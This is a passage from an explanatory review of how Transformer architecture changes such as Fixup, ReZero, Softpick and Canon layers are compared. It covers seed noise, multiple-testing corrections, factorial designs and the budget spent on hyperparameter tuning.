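Fixup and ReZero are both designed to make normalisation unnecessary by using better starting values. With ordinary initialisation and no normalisation, the output of each residual branch initially has about the same variance as its input, so the variance of the state doubles with every addition. After 24 additions it would be about 17 million times as large.

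Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, replaced normalisation with three changes. They set the starting weights of the last layer in each residual branch, and of the final prediction layer, to zero. They multiplied the starting weights of the other layers in each branch by L^(−1/(2m−2)), where L is the number of branches and m the number of layers in each, which gives 1/√L for a branch with two layers. They also added a few single-number biases and multipliers. On German–English translation, Fixup scored 34.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 34.2 with layer normalisation. On English–German, both scored 29.3.

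Image experiments with Fixup show how differences in regularisation can look like differences in architecture. A 50-layer network with Fixup had an error rate of 27.6% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 23.6% with batch normalisation, the standard method for such networks. Adding a regulariser, with its strength tuned for each network, narrowed the gap to 0.7 percentage points (24.0% against 23.3%).

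Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, removed Norm and gave each layer one learned number α:

new x = x + α F(x), with α = 0 at the start.

A ReZero network initially passes its input through unchanged. It brings in each layer gradually by multiplying the layer's output by a learned weight, α, that starts at 0. On Enwik8, a 12-layer ReZero model reached 1.2 bits per character in 8,800 steps, while a post-norm Transformer with a learning-rate warm-up took 13,690. "ReZero is All You Need" reports this as a 56% speed-up. A pre-norm model took 17,765 steps, and ReZero took 14,506 when α started at 1.

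The speed-up did not improve the final score, which was 1.17 for both the 12-layer ReZero model and the ordinary Transformer. With 64 layers, the ordinary Transformer diverged, as did ReZero with α starting at 1, but ReZero with α starting at 0 reached 1.11.

ReZero and Fixup did badly in the 2021 study, but they were trained with a different optimiser from the baseline. Narang and colleagues used Adam for both methods because they behaved differently with Adafactor, the study's standard optimiser, which was kept for the baseline. The gaps of 0.080 and 0.200 therefore reflect optimiser and architecture together. The study also used no dropout in pretraining, whereas Zhang, Dauphin and Ma had credited dropout with keeping Fixup from overfitting. On translation, the language task where Fixup had originally done well, the gaps were much smaller, with BLEU scores of 26.37 for ReZero, 26.31 for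 Fixup and 26.62 for the baseline.

### An attempt to rescue the Universal Transformer

The Universal Transformer applies one block repeatedly and uses a learned rule to determine when to stop refining each token. Its inventors had reported better results than the ordinary Transformer. Under the fixed recipe, it reached a short-run loss of about 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline.

Narang and colleagues suspected that the recipe was at fault and tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the functions inside the block, the learning-rate schedule and the width. Only two beat the untuned result. The better one reached a loss of 2.265, which was 0.135 lower than the untuned model's but still 0.083 higher than the baseline's. The improvement from tuning was more than twice SwiGLU's gain over ReLU.

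The successful configurations used slightly larger models and two repetitions instead of 16, so the tuning worked by removing most of the repetition that defines the design. The search was also small, at 25 configurations. Melis and colleagues tried about 1,500 for one LSTM, although each of their runs used far less compute.

### The 2026 update

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison with newer designs and larger models. Their baseline, modelled on Llama 2, has 24 layers and 1.2 billion weights, and already includes two of the 2021 winners, RMS normalisation and SwiGLU. They trained every model on 23 billion tokens with the same settings. They tested 19 modifications, because their advertised total of 20 includes the baseline.

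Their main measure is the average accuracy on 12 question-answering and reasoning tasks. They prefer it to loss because a model can match the baseline's loss and still do much worse on tasks. Three baseline runs with different seeds scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853. The mean is 0.4829 and the standard deviation 0.00208, or about a fifth of a percentage point. For each modification, z is the distance from the baseline mean in units of this standard deviation:

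| Change | What it does | Accuracy | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | 0.4922 | +4.47 | 0.000008 |
| HybridNorm | Uses post-norm in the feed-forward part | 0.4896 | +3.19 | 0.0014 |
| QK-Norm | Normalises queries and keys | 0.4882 | +2.51 | 0.012 |
| ReLU² | Squares ReLU, with no gate | 0.4878 | +2.36 | 0.018 |
| GEGLU | Replaces Swish with GELU in the gate | 0.4834 | +0.20 | 0.84 |
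| LayerScale | Scales each branch by numbers starting at 0.0001 | 0.4738 | −4.42 | 0.00001 |
| HyperConnections | Keeps more than one running state | 0.4626 | −9.79 | below 10⁻⁶ |
| AttnRes | Learns which earlier layers to draw on | 0.4218 | −29.5 | below 10⁻⁶ |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each token independently, without softmax | 0.3217 | −77.7 | below 10⁻⁶ |

By the usual rule of two standard deviations, six of the 19 changes helped, six hurt and seven made no difference. GEGLU was indistinguishable from SwiGLU, as in the earlier studies. ReLU² did at least as well as SwiGLU with the same number of weights, which suggests that gating isn't the only way to improve on plain ReLU.

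### The Bonferroni correction

If none of the 19 changes had any effect, independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would still have a 62% chance (1 − 0.95^19) of producing at least one false positive.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/19 = 0.0026. Multiplying each p-value by 19 and keeping the threshold at 0.05 is equivalent. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 0.05, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The bound holds even if the tests are related, as they are here because all 19 use the same baseline runs, and an unusually low baseline would make every modification look better. The correction also misses some real but modest gains.

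Multiplying each p-value by 19, the number of modifications tested, gives 0.00015 for Softpick, 0.027 for HybridNorm and 0.23 for QK-Norm. Only the first two remain significant, so Zhao and colleagues report two reliable improvements out of 19.

### How far three baseline runs can go

These p-values assume that 0.00208 is the true standard deviation of a run, although it is only an estimate from three runs. The calculation also ignores the error in the baseline's mean.

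Both problems have a standard fix. If one run has variance σ², the mean of three runs has variance σ²/3, so the difference between a new run and that mean has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/3) = 1.155 times σ. When σ itself comes from three runs, the multiplier for 95% confidence is 4.303 instead of the familiar 1.96. This number comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in σ. A single new run must therefore lie

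4.303 × 1.155 = 4.97

standard deviations from the baseline mean, which is about 1.03 percentage points here. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating gains below about 0.5 points as noise.

None of the six apparent improvements reaches the uncorrected threshold of 4.97 standard deviations. Softpick's improvement is 4.47 standard deviations (p = 0.06) and HybridNorm's is 3.19 (p = 0.11). After correction for 19 tests, a single run would need to be about 22 standard deviations from the baseline. Only AttnRes, sigmoid attention and SSMax, another softmax replacement, differ by that much, and all three did worse than the baseline. More baseline runs would have lowered the uncorrected threshold considerably, to 3.0 standard deviations with five runs and 2.4 with ten.

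The evidence for Softpick is better than a single run, because Zhao and colleagues trained it with three seeds, which scored 0.4922, 0.4905 and 0.4931. A Welch's t-test against the three baseline runs gives p = 0.005. They say this evidence doesn't depend on how many modifications they tested, but they appear to have chosen Softpick for extra runs because it had done so well. Multiplying the p-value by 19 to correct for this selection gives 0.10.

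The two later seeds avoid most of this problem, since they played no part in the choice. They average 0.4918, almost the same as the first run, so that run's score was not due to luck. Comparing only these two seeds with the baseline gives a p-value of about 0.02. Softpick probably helps in this setting, by a little under one percentage point.

It is unclear whether the noise estimate includes variation in data order. According to the main text, each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, but according to an appendix, the data order was fixed throughout. The difference may not matter much, judging by the pretraining runs of Kim and colleagues.

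### What happened at 3 billion weights

Zhao and colleagues then trained 13 of the models, including the baseline, with 28 layers and 3 billion weights. HybridNorm, SSMax and HyperConnections diverged. HybridNorm did so with all three seeds they tried, between steps 2,800 and 3,500, shortly after the learning rate peaked. They attribute this to post-norm, which is known to make activations grow in deep networks.

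The seven promising changes that finished all beat the 3-billion-weight baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues stress that each effect had the same direction as in the smaller models. But all seven comparisons use the same single baseline run. Even the smallest gain is as large as the biggest gain at 1.2 billion weights, as would be expected if that baseline run had come out low. Softpick fell from first place to sixth of the seven, and the combination of QK-Norm and GEGLU rose to first.

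### Simplified versions of the published designs

The fixed recipe also tested some designs in a different form from the one their inventors had proposed. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define the weight of token i as

max(0, exp(s_i) − 1) / (|exp(s_1) − 1| + |exp(s_2) − 1| + …).

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent computed ordinary softmax weights, subtracted 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, and replaced negative results with zero. For the scores 2, 0.5, 0 and −1, softmax gives 0.71, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.04. The original Softpick gives 0.83, 0.08, 0 and 0, and the Tencent version gives 0.46, 0, 0 and 0.

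The original function did not scale well. In Zuhri and colleagues' experiments, it roughly matched softmax in a 340-million-weight model, with a training loss within 0.004 of softmax's. In a 1.8-billion-weight model trained with softmax's hyperparameters, its training loss was 0.12 higher than softmax's, and its accuracy on one set of science questions was 68.6%, compared with 72.7% for softmax. The Tencent result is therefore evidence for a related function and doesn't replicate the original.

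HybridNorm has a similar gap. Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combine post-norm in the feed-forward network with separate normalisation of the queries, keys and values in attention, and argue that the second part stabilises training. The Tencent version uses ordinary pre-norm in attention instead. The original models also had only 16 layers, while the model that diverged had 28. The divergence shows that the simplified version is fragile at that depth, but it is unclear whether the full design would be too.

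### Whether a fixed recipe is fair

The recipe was chosen because it worked for the baseline, but a new design may need a different learning rate, warm-up or starting scale. If it does, using the same recipe for both compares a tuned model with an untuned one. The Universal Transformer's improvement of 0.135 shows how large this handicap can be.

Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that plain HyperConnections often train unstably. In *mHC* (2025) they required the matrix that mixes the parallel states to have non-negative entries, with each row and column adding up to 1. Products of such matrices have the same property, so the signal cannot grow out of control as it passes through many layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model series that uses the restricted version. Researchers testing the idea under one recipe would have rejected it before anyone found the fix, although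 the Tencent team's simplified HyperConnections also differ from the design DeepSeek started with.

One of Narang and colleagues' two replies to this objection is that a truly useful change should work without special tuning. This is a reasonable standard for someone who wants to change one line in a working training program and cannot run a new hyperparameter search. Changes that meet it also tend to be widely adopted, as SwiGLU and RMS normalisation were.

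Their other reply is that if the hyperparameters were to blame, at least a few of the many designs should have happened to suit them. This is less convincing. If the recipe is tuned for the baseline, a new design can at best be equally well tuned, if it happens to prefer the same settings. Otherwise it performs worse than it could, so the test tends to underestimate new designs.

Zhao and colleagues keep the recipe fixed because tuning each design separately would bring back the differences in effort that they wanted to remove. They also cite the Universal Transformer, for which they count 23 of 25 configurations as failures. Those 23 did not beat the untuned Universal Transformer, and all 25 lost to the ordinary Transformer. This supports a fixed recipe for one design, but they acknowledge that a different recipe might have stabilised the three models that diverged.

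A win under a fixed recipe is therefore stronger evidence than a loss, provided the recipe suits the baseline. SwiGLU beat ReLU with settings that T5's developers had chosen for ReLU. LayerScale did worse than its baseline, but this is much weaker evidence because Zhao and colleagues tried only one starting value for its scaling factors, the original paper's 0.0001. They suspect that a branch scaled down this much learned too slowly to catch up within 23 billion tokens.

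## Small Transformers trained with repeated seeds

The Tencent team tested most of its 19 modifications with only one training run each. When other recent studies repeated their runs with new seeds, some gains remained and others disappeared, and one change helped or hurt depending on what else was in the model.

### Five changes in 16 combinations

The most careful of these studies is by Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, who tested five popular changes together. The baseline is a Transformer with eight layers and 51 million weights, and every model trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The changes were:

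- Mixture of experts. Seven of the eight layers replace the feed-forward network with 32 small ones, the experts. A router picks three of them for each token, and one more expert always runs.
- Muon, an optimiser that evens out each update to a weight matrix across directions. It replaces AdamW for the hidden matrices.
- A Gated DeltaNet hybrid. Six of the eight attention layers give way to recurrent layers, which keep the past in a small matrix and overwrite old entries that resemble new ones.
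- Extra normalisation, which rescales the output of each part of a block as well as its input.
- An attention gate, the learned multiplier from gated attention. To pay for its weights, Sengupta narrowed the feed-forward layers.

Five changes that can each be on or off give 32 combinations. Sengupta ran the 16 that have one, three or all five changes on, and trained each with two seeds, for 32 runs in total. This is a fractional factorial design. Each change is on in eight of the 16 combinations and off in the other eight, and every other change is on in half of each group.

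The effect of a change is then a contrast:

contrast = average loss of the eight combinations with the change − average loss of the eight without it.

The other four changes appear equally often on both sides of each contrast, so their own effects cancel. Each contrast uses every run, with 16 on each side. Testing the changes one at a time with the same precision would take 16 runs of the baseline and 16 of each changed model, or 96 in all.

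Running only half of the combinations makes some effects impossible to separate, a problem called aliasing. If each change is coded +1 when on and −1 when off, the five codes in every chosen combination multiply to +1, so the gate's code equals the product of the other four. The gate's contrast therefore includes any effect that arises only from the other four changes acting jointly. Similarly, the interaction of any two changes cannot be separated from the joint interaction of the other three. Running more seeds does not remove aliasing.

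These are the contrasts in nats, where a negative number means that the change lowered the loss:

| Change | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.098 |
| Muon | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.051 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.037 |
| Extra normalisation | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.019 |
| Attention gate | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.002 |

The seed noise of a single run was 0.0036 nats, so the standard error of a mean contrast is 0.0036 × √(1/16 + 1/16), or 0.0013. After correcting for 15 comparisons (five changes and ten pairs), Sengupta treats any contrast within 0.0043 nats of zero as possible noise. Four of the five changes are far outside that margin.

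The largest gain is the hardest to credit to the design, because the expert models hold 161 million weights, three times as many as the baseline, though they use about 52 million on any one token. The extra capacity may explain much of the gain. The Muon comparison is between two complete optimiser recipes, and Sengupta chose a learning rate for each in preliminary sweeps.

A second seed also helped confirm a gain. With only one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the contrasts, assuming that most changes had no effect. Most did have an effect, so the estimate of 0.020 nats was nearly six times too high. By that estimate, the benefit of extra normalisation could have been chance, but the second seed gave almost the same benefit.

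### Why the attention gate's gain disappeared

Adding only the attention gate to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 in one pair of runs. The gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.0036 × √2, or 0.0051, so this gain was 3.7 standard deviations and probably not luck. Across the 16 combinations, though, the gate raised the loss slightly on average.

The contrasts for pairs of changes help explain this. If joint effects of three or more changes are negligible, the gate's effect is its own contrast plus the gate-Muon contrast in models trained with Muon, and its own contrast minus the gate-Muon contrast in models trained with AdamW. The gate-Muon contrast is +0.0116, so the gate raised the loss by about 0.013 with Muon and lowered it by about 0.010 with AdamW. A researcher who tested the gate with only one of these optimisers would have been misled about its effect with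 the other.

Other pairs interact too. Muon lowered the loss by 0.063 in models with ordinary attention but by only 0.038 in the Gated DeltaNet hybrids. Extra normalisation lowered it by 0.031 in the expert models and by 0.008 in the others. The gains still mostly add up, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss with both seeds.

The pair contrasts do not account for the gate's original gain of 0.019, however. To predict its effect when everything else is off, one subtracts its four pair contrasts from its own:

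0.0018 − (0.0116 − 0.0068 − 0.0052 + 0.0012) = +0.0010.

The predicted change is almost zero, about four standard deviations from the measured value. Either the single baseline run performed unusually badly, or the joint effects of three or more changes are not negligible. If they are not negligible, aliasing would also affect the other contrasts, though probably not enough to cast doubt on the four large ones.

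Training with several seeds does not protect against mistakes in the code. During development, a faulty normalisation routine let each position use information from the next token, and the loss became very low. Sengupta confirmed the leak by altering future tokens and checking whether earlier outputs changed. Tests on narrower models had missed it. A new architecture with a leak like this would beat its baseline with every seed.

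### The Three-Phase Transformer and seed 42

*Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) describes a design named after three-phase electric power. It divides each token's vector into three equal stripes. Every block normalises the stripes separately and rotates pairs of numbers within them, with rotation angles 120° apart between stripes. The model also receives a fixed signal that fades with position in the text.

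To test whether three stripes were special, Abu Ayyash trained versions with other numbers of stripes. The one-stripe version keeps the rotations and the position signal but removes the division into parts. In a model with 5.5 million weights, one stripe gave a perplexity of 13.63, better than the 13.90 for three. The gap was about six times the standard deviation of 0.046 across five seeds of the three-stripe model.

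Abu Ayyash then trained both versions with 123 million weights on WikiText-103, using seed 42, and the order reversed. The three-stripe model reached 16.06 and the one-stripe model 16.17, and the three-stripe model was ahead at all 30 checkpoints. This fitted an appealing explanation, in which stripes that share their rotation angles regularise a large model and restrict a small one. Two more seeds for each version undid it:

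| Seed | Three stripes | One stripe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 | +0.13 |
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 | +0.21 |
| Mean | 16.17 | 16.09 | +0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.161 |

One stripe was better with two of the three seeds and slightly better on average. The standard error of the average difference is 0.093, larger than the difference itself, so the data don't show which version is better. Seed 42 gave the best three-stripe run and the worst one-stripe run, so comparing the versions on that seed alone favours three stripes more than any of the other eight ways to pair their runs.

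The lead at 30 checkpoints was weaker evidence than it had looked, because all 30 came from the same two runs and a run that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. Among the three-stripe runs, seed 42 also had the lowest loss at every checkpoint Abu Ayyash sampled.

Giving both versions the same seed did not cancel the noise either. If a seed helped or hurt both versions alike, the differences between their scores would vary less than they would for independent runs. Independent runs with these standard deviations would give differences with a standard deviation of about 0.125, but the observed value is 0.161.

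The paper's main claim is based on a different comparison, between the full three-stripe design and an ordinary Transformer. The new design lowered perplexity by 7.2%, from 17.31 to 16.06. The ordinary Transformer was run only once, again with seed 42, and the new design's score is the best of its three seeds. With the mean of the three, the gain is still 6.6%, or 0.068 nats. That is more than ten times the seed noise, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

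A more serious problem is that the ordinary Transformer multiplies its word vectors by √768, or about 28, and the new design does not. In the 5.5-million-weight model, Abu Ayyash had found that removing a similar multiplier, along with a learned factor that was cancelling it out, lowered the loss by 0.030 nats. An unknown part of the 0.068 may therefore come from this scaling choice rather than from stripes or rotations. More seeds for the baseline would not settle this, but one run of the baseline without the multiplier would help.

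### How large seed noise is, and where it comes from

Several studies have now measured the seed noise of validation loss in pretraining:

| Study | Weights | Training text | Standard deviation in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 300M | 200M tokens, repeated | 0.0082 |
| Abu Ayyash, three stripes | 123M | 140M tokens, seven passes | 0.0059 |
| Abu Ayyash, one stripe | 123M | 140M tokens, seven passes | 0.0050 |
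| Sengupta | 51M in use | 300M tokens | 0.0036 |
| Abu Ayyash, three stripes | 5.5M | Short children's stories | 0.0033 |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50M | 6B tokens | 0.0027 |

The noisiest models are the larger ones trained for many passes over a small text. This is only a pattern, because the studies differ in many other ways, and several of the figures rest on three or five runs. The gap between two single runs has a standard deviation between 0.004 and 0.012 nats, so a reported gain of 0.01 nats could easily be noise in one set-up and fairly good evidence in another.

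Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million weights and found that results varied almost as much when they changed only the starting weights or only the data order as when they changed both. They also combined several runs into an ensemble, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities that its members give to each token. Varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gave most of the ensemble's benefit.

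That benefit is far larger than the seed noise. From their fitted curve, a single model of this size has a loss of about 3.60. An ensemble of three such models got below 3.43, a gain of at least 0.17 nats, or about twenty times the standard deviation between runs. The reason is visible in the arithmetic:

loss of the ensemble = average loss of its members + average of ln Z,

where Z is computed at each position. It is the sum, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of the geometric mean of the members' probabilities. If the members agree completely, Z is 1 and the ensemble gains nothing. Suppose that two models choose between two words, and one gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the other gives 0.2 and 0.8. Both geometric means are 0.4, so Z is 0.8 and the loss falls by 0.22. A large gain therefore means that the members make quite different predictions, even though their losses are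 almost the same.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this disagreement directly. They took Transformers with 14 to 410 million weights, each trained with five seeds, and compared the predictions of different seeds on 4,662 tokens of text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p × ln(p/q),

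where p and q are the probabilities that two models give to the same token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree.

The disagreement rises and falls during training:

- Until about step 16, the models still give every token roughly the same probability, and nothing much changes.
- From step 16 to 256, they learn how common each word is, and their predictions become very similar.
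- From step 256 to about 2,000, they begin to use the context, each in its own way, and their predictions move apart quickly.
- After that they slowly come together again. The larger models do so faster, and the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

The loss falls steadily during training. By the end, the models' predictions agree well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but they disagree more on rare words than they did before training. Validation loss averages over all of these tokens, while a test question may depend on just one.

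### Benchmark accuracy across eight seeds

Accuracy on question benchmarks varies more than loss does. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) used eight seeds to train the same Transformer with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic work on new architectures. Accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), 3 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), and 1 to 3 on similar tests. The variation reached 8 and 9 points on tasks where the model had to write out an answer found in a document.

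Allen-Zhu then fixed the data order and changed only the starting weights, but the results still varied substantially. Only perplexity and HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, were fairly stable.

If these swings are gaps between the best and worst of eight runs, the standard deviation is about a third as large, because the range of eight normally distributed values averages 2.85 standard deviations. A 4-point swing then implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and two runs of the same model would typically differ by 1 to 2 points. Allen-Zhu cites gains of about 2 points as typical of small improvements at this scale.

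Averaging over many benchmarks reduces noise, which partly explains why the Tencent team's baseline runs, averaged over 12 tasks, had a standard deviation of only a fifth of a point. It also makes a study with few repeated seeds easier to judge. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models for 500 steps on artificial sequences of interleaved brackets before ordinary training on 21 billion tokens. This changes only the starting weights for ordinary training. It raised the average score over ten benchmarks by 0.8 points in models with 500 million weights, 1.4 points at 1 billion and 1.3 points at 3 billion.

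They call a gain stable if its mean exceeds its standard deviation over the later checkpoints of training. But those checkpoints come from one run, as in the Three-Phase comparison, so they are weak evidence of what another seed would give. Only one of their settings had three seeds.

The better evidence is that the gain recurred in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and training data that the researchers tested. In those 10, the bracket sequences beat a control trained for the same 500 steps on ordinary text. If the two were equally good and the combinations independent, 10 or more wins would happen about 2% of the time, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the result.

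### Synthetic tasks as a remedy

Allen-Zhu concludes that real text at this scale is too noisy for fine comparisons of architectures, and that researchers should test them on synthetic tasks first. A program generates unlimited training data for each task, and each task requires one skill:

- Reasoning depth. The model sees a shuffled list of arrows that together form a loop of up to 375 names, and must say which name comes, for example, eight steps after a given one. It has to answer at once, without writing out the steps.
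- Reasoning breadth. Given a network of dependencies, the model lists everything that one item depends on, in a valid order.
- Knowledge capacity. The model reads invented biographies 100 times each, and the score is the number of bits of fact it stores per weight.
- Knowledge manipulation. The model works out arithmetic expressions modulo 23 in a single step.
- Language structure. The model learns to produce sentences that follow an artificial grammar.

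The training data include easy and intermediate cases, so the models learn the harder ones reliably. Differences between architectures are also much larger on these tasks than on real benchmarks. Allen-Zhu used the tasks to develop Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a trained weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it. Canon layers let a Transformer follow chains two to four times as long and increased its reasoning breadth by about 30%.

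On real text, a Transformer with 1.3 billion weights performed about equally well with and without Canon layers. Larger effects from the synthetic results did carry over. A Transformer with no information about word positions did badly, and Canon layers brought it up to the standard model's level. Transformers also beat models that compress the past into a fixed-size memory on tasks that require finding a fact in a text.

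Some differences on synthetic tasks did not carry over to real text, though. Removing a small convolution from Gated DeltaNet ruined its arithmetic and grammar scores but hardly affected the model when it was trained on real text.

Allen-Zhu's explanation for such a mismatch is that real training at this scale is too weak to reveal the difference. In a test with three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, all of the models got 30% to 36% right, which is what guessing would give. If no model can combine two facts, an advantage in combining eight would not appear in the results. Another possible explanation is that the skill matters little for ordinary language. The synthetic tasks cannot distinguish between these explanations.

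The choice of tasks also affects the result. Allen-Zhu chose not to test written-out reasoning or the ability to handle texts longer than those in training, so the results don't reflect a design's strengths in either. The knowledge task stops at 100 readings because longer training makes the architectures perform more alike. The advantage in reasoning depth also comes from faster learning, and Allen-Zhu expects that an ordinary Transformer could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

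The synthetic tasks still need repeated runs. Most of their scores are the best of four runs with different learning rates and the same seed. A doubling of reasoning depth is probably too large to be luck, but a small gap between two scores could be luck.

Allen-Zhu has since trained models with 1 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of real text. Canon layers clearly improved the Transformer in these models, as the synthetic tasks had suggested. These runs used 10 to 20 times as much text as the earlier runs that were too noisy to show the improvement.

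## Equal tuning effort: comparisons that change when both sides are tuned

Repeating a run with new seeds measures the noise around one configuration. If that configuration suits one architecture better than the other, extra seeds only make the unfair result look more certain. Researchers can fix this by tuning both models, but the result then depends on how long they search for each. A longer search can raise the best score found but never lower it, so readers can't interpret that score without knowing how many configurations the researchers tried.

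### Expected best score for a given number of trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to report this. Their method assumes random search, in which every trial draws its settings from the same ranges, independently of the other trials. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n trials score at most v, which has probability P(score ≤ v)^n. Subtracting the probability that all of them score below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v, so

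expected best of n trials = Σ v × [P(score ≤ v)^n − P(score < v)^n],

where the sum runs over the possible scores v. The search itself supplies the probabilities, since P(score ≤ v) is roughly the share of trials that scored v or less. The method therefore needs no extra training.

Suppose a random configuration scores 80, 82 or 85 with equal chance:

| Trials | Chance that the best is 80 | Chance that the best is 82 | Chance that the best is 85 | Expected best |
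|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 82.3 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 83.4 |
| 5 | 1/243 | 31/243 | 211/243 | 84.6 |

Two groups could expect to report scores 2.3 points apart for the same model only because one tried a single configuration and the other tried five.

When each model's expected best score is plotted against n, the curves can cross. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random configurations each of a convolutional network and logistic regression, a simple classifier that counts words, on a task of rating film reviews from one to five. Logistic regression had the higher expected best accuracy for searches of up to about 10 trials, and the convolutional network did for longer searches.

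In another experiment they measured the budget in hours. They gave a classifier either fixed word vectors or vectors from ELMo, a pretrained network whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. With less than two hours, the fixed vectors did best. Between about six hours and a day, ELMo with frozen weights did better, and with ten days it was better to fine-tune ELMo as well. Other researchers had concluded that freezing was better, but on this evidence that is true only for a certain range of budgets.

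The formula cannot predict what a search longer than the one that was run would find. It also doesn't apply to tuners that choose each configuration based on earlier results, like the one Melis and colleagues used when their LSTM outperformed newer designs.

With few trials the estimate also tends to be too low. If three trials score 80, 82 and 85, the best is 85, but the formula gives 84.0 for n = 3 because it samples the trials with replacement and so allows for drawing the 80 three times. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators by how often each led to the wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. The two biased ones did so least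 often. For comparing models, an estimate that is slightly low for both but varies less between searches can be the better choice.

### Small models need longer searches

The number of tuning trials needed depends on the size of the model. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers with 4 to 268 million weights on educational web text. For each trial, they drew seven training settings at random, including the batch size, the weight decay and the learning rate, which ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. They ran more than 800 trials at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest. All trials used the same seeds, so the differences come mainly from the settings.

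They judged the length of a search by whether it revealed a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss of a well-tuned model from its size and training data:

loss = e + a/p^r + b/d^s.

Here p is the number of weights, d is the number of training tokens, and e is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Lourie and colleagues fitted the constants to the best losses at 4 to 34 million weights and used them to predict the best losses of larger models. With 4 trials per size, the losses showed no trend, and with 16 they were still too noisy to fit. With 64 the trend was clear but the predictions were poor, and with 256 they were accurate.

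Other researchers had concluded that scaling laws from models below about 100 million weights are unreliable. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to short hyperparameter searches. Researchers often disagree about how to count a model's weights, so they also tried six ways and found that the choice made little difference.

Good configurations are rarer for small models. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random trials ended within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million weights. With four trials, the chance that at least one lands in this range is therefore 28% for the small model and 73% for the large one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 37 trials at 4 million weights and 10 at 134 million.

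But a margin of 0.1 bits per character is wide. If a token averages four characters, it equals 0.28 nats per token, about six times SwiGLU's gain over ReLU. Being in this range is enough to avoid a badly tuned model, but measuring a gain of 0.05 nats requires getting much closer to the optimum.

How fast a search closes the remaining gap depends on what Lourie and colleagues call the effective number of hyperparameters. This is the number of independent directions in which a change of settings noticeably affects the loss near the optimum. A model may have seven settings and an effective number of one, if only one combination of them matters much. Ignoring seed noise, and counting only trials near the optimum, the expected gap between the best of n trials and the optimum is

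- 2R / ((n + 1)(n + 2)) if the effective number is one
- R / (n + 1) if it is two

where R is the range of losses in that region. After ten trials, 1.5% of the range remains in the first case and 9.1% in the second. In these experiments the effective number fell as models grew, and reached one for the larger models. Lourie and colleagues warn that a different rule for setting hyperparameters might change this pattern.

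Sensitivity to tuning fades only when model size and training data grow together. Using one recipe for all designs, as Zhao and colleagues did for their 19 Transformer modifications, is therefore less of a handicap at 1.2 billion weights than at 5 or 50 million, the sizes of several models in the repeated-seed studies. But a large model that trains on little text can still be hard to tune.

### Pre-norm against post-norm

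Lourie and colleagues applied their method to the choice between pre-norm, which normalises the input of each part of a block, and post-norm, which normalises the state after each addition. Researchers took about three years to settle on pre-norm, and in 2019 one influential study still found post-norm better for translation when data was plentiful.

They compared the two at three sizes, and also drew the number of layers and attention heads at random:

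| | 4M weights | 34M weights | 134M weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm trials | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Post-norm trials | 511 | 512 | 128 |
| Trials that cost as much as one run with 1 billion weights | 65,536 | 1,024 | 64 |

By the last row, the whole comparison had used about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-weight model, nearly all of it on the 134-million-weight models.

Both designs started from the same random configurations, but post-norm was harder to tune, so it got about four times as many trials at the two smaller sizes. Because equal numbers of trials would have left post-norm further from its best settings, the extra trials make a win for pre-norm more convincing.

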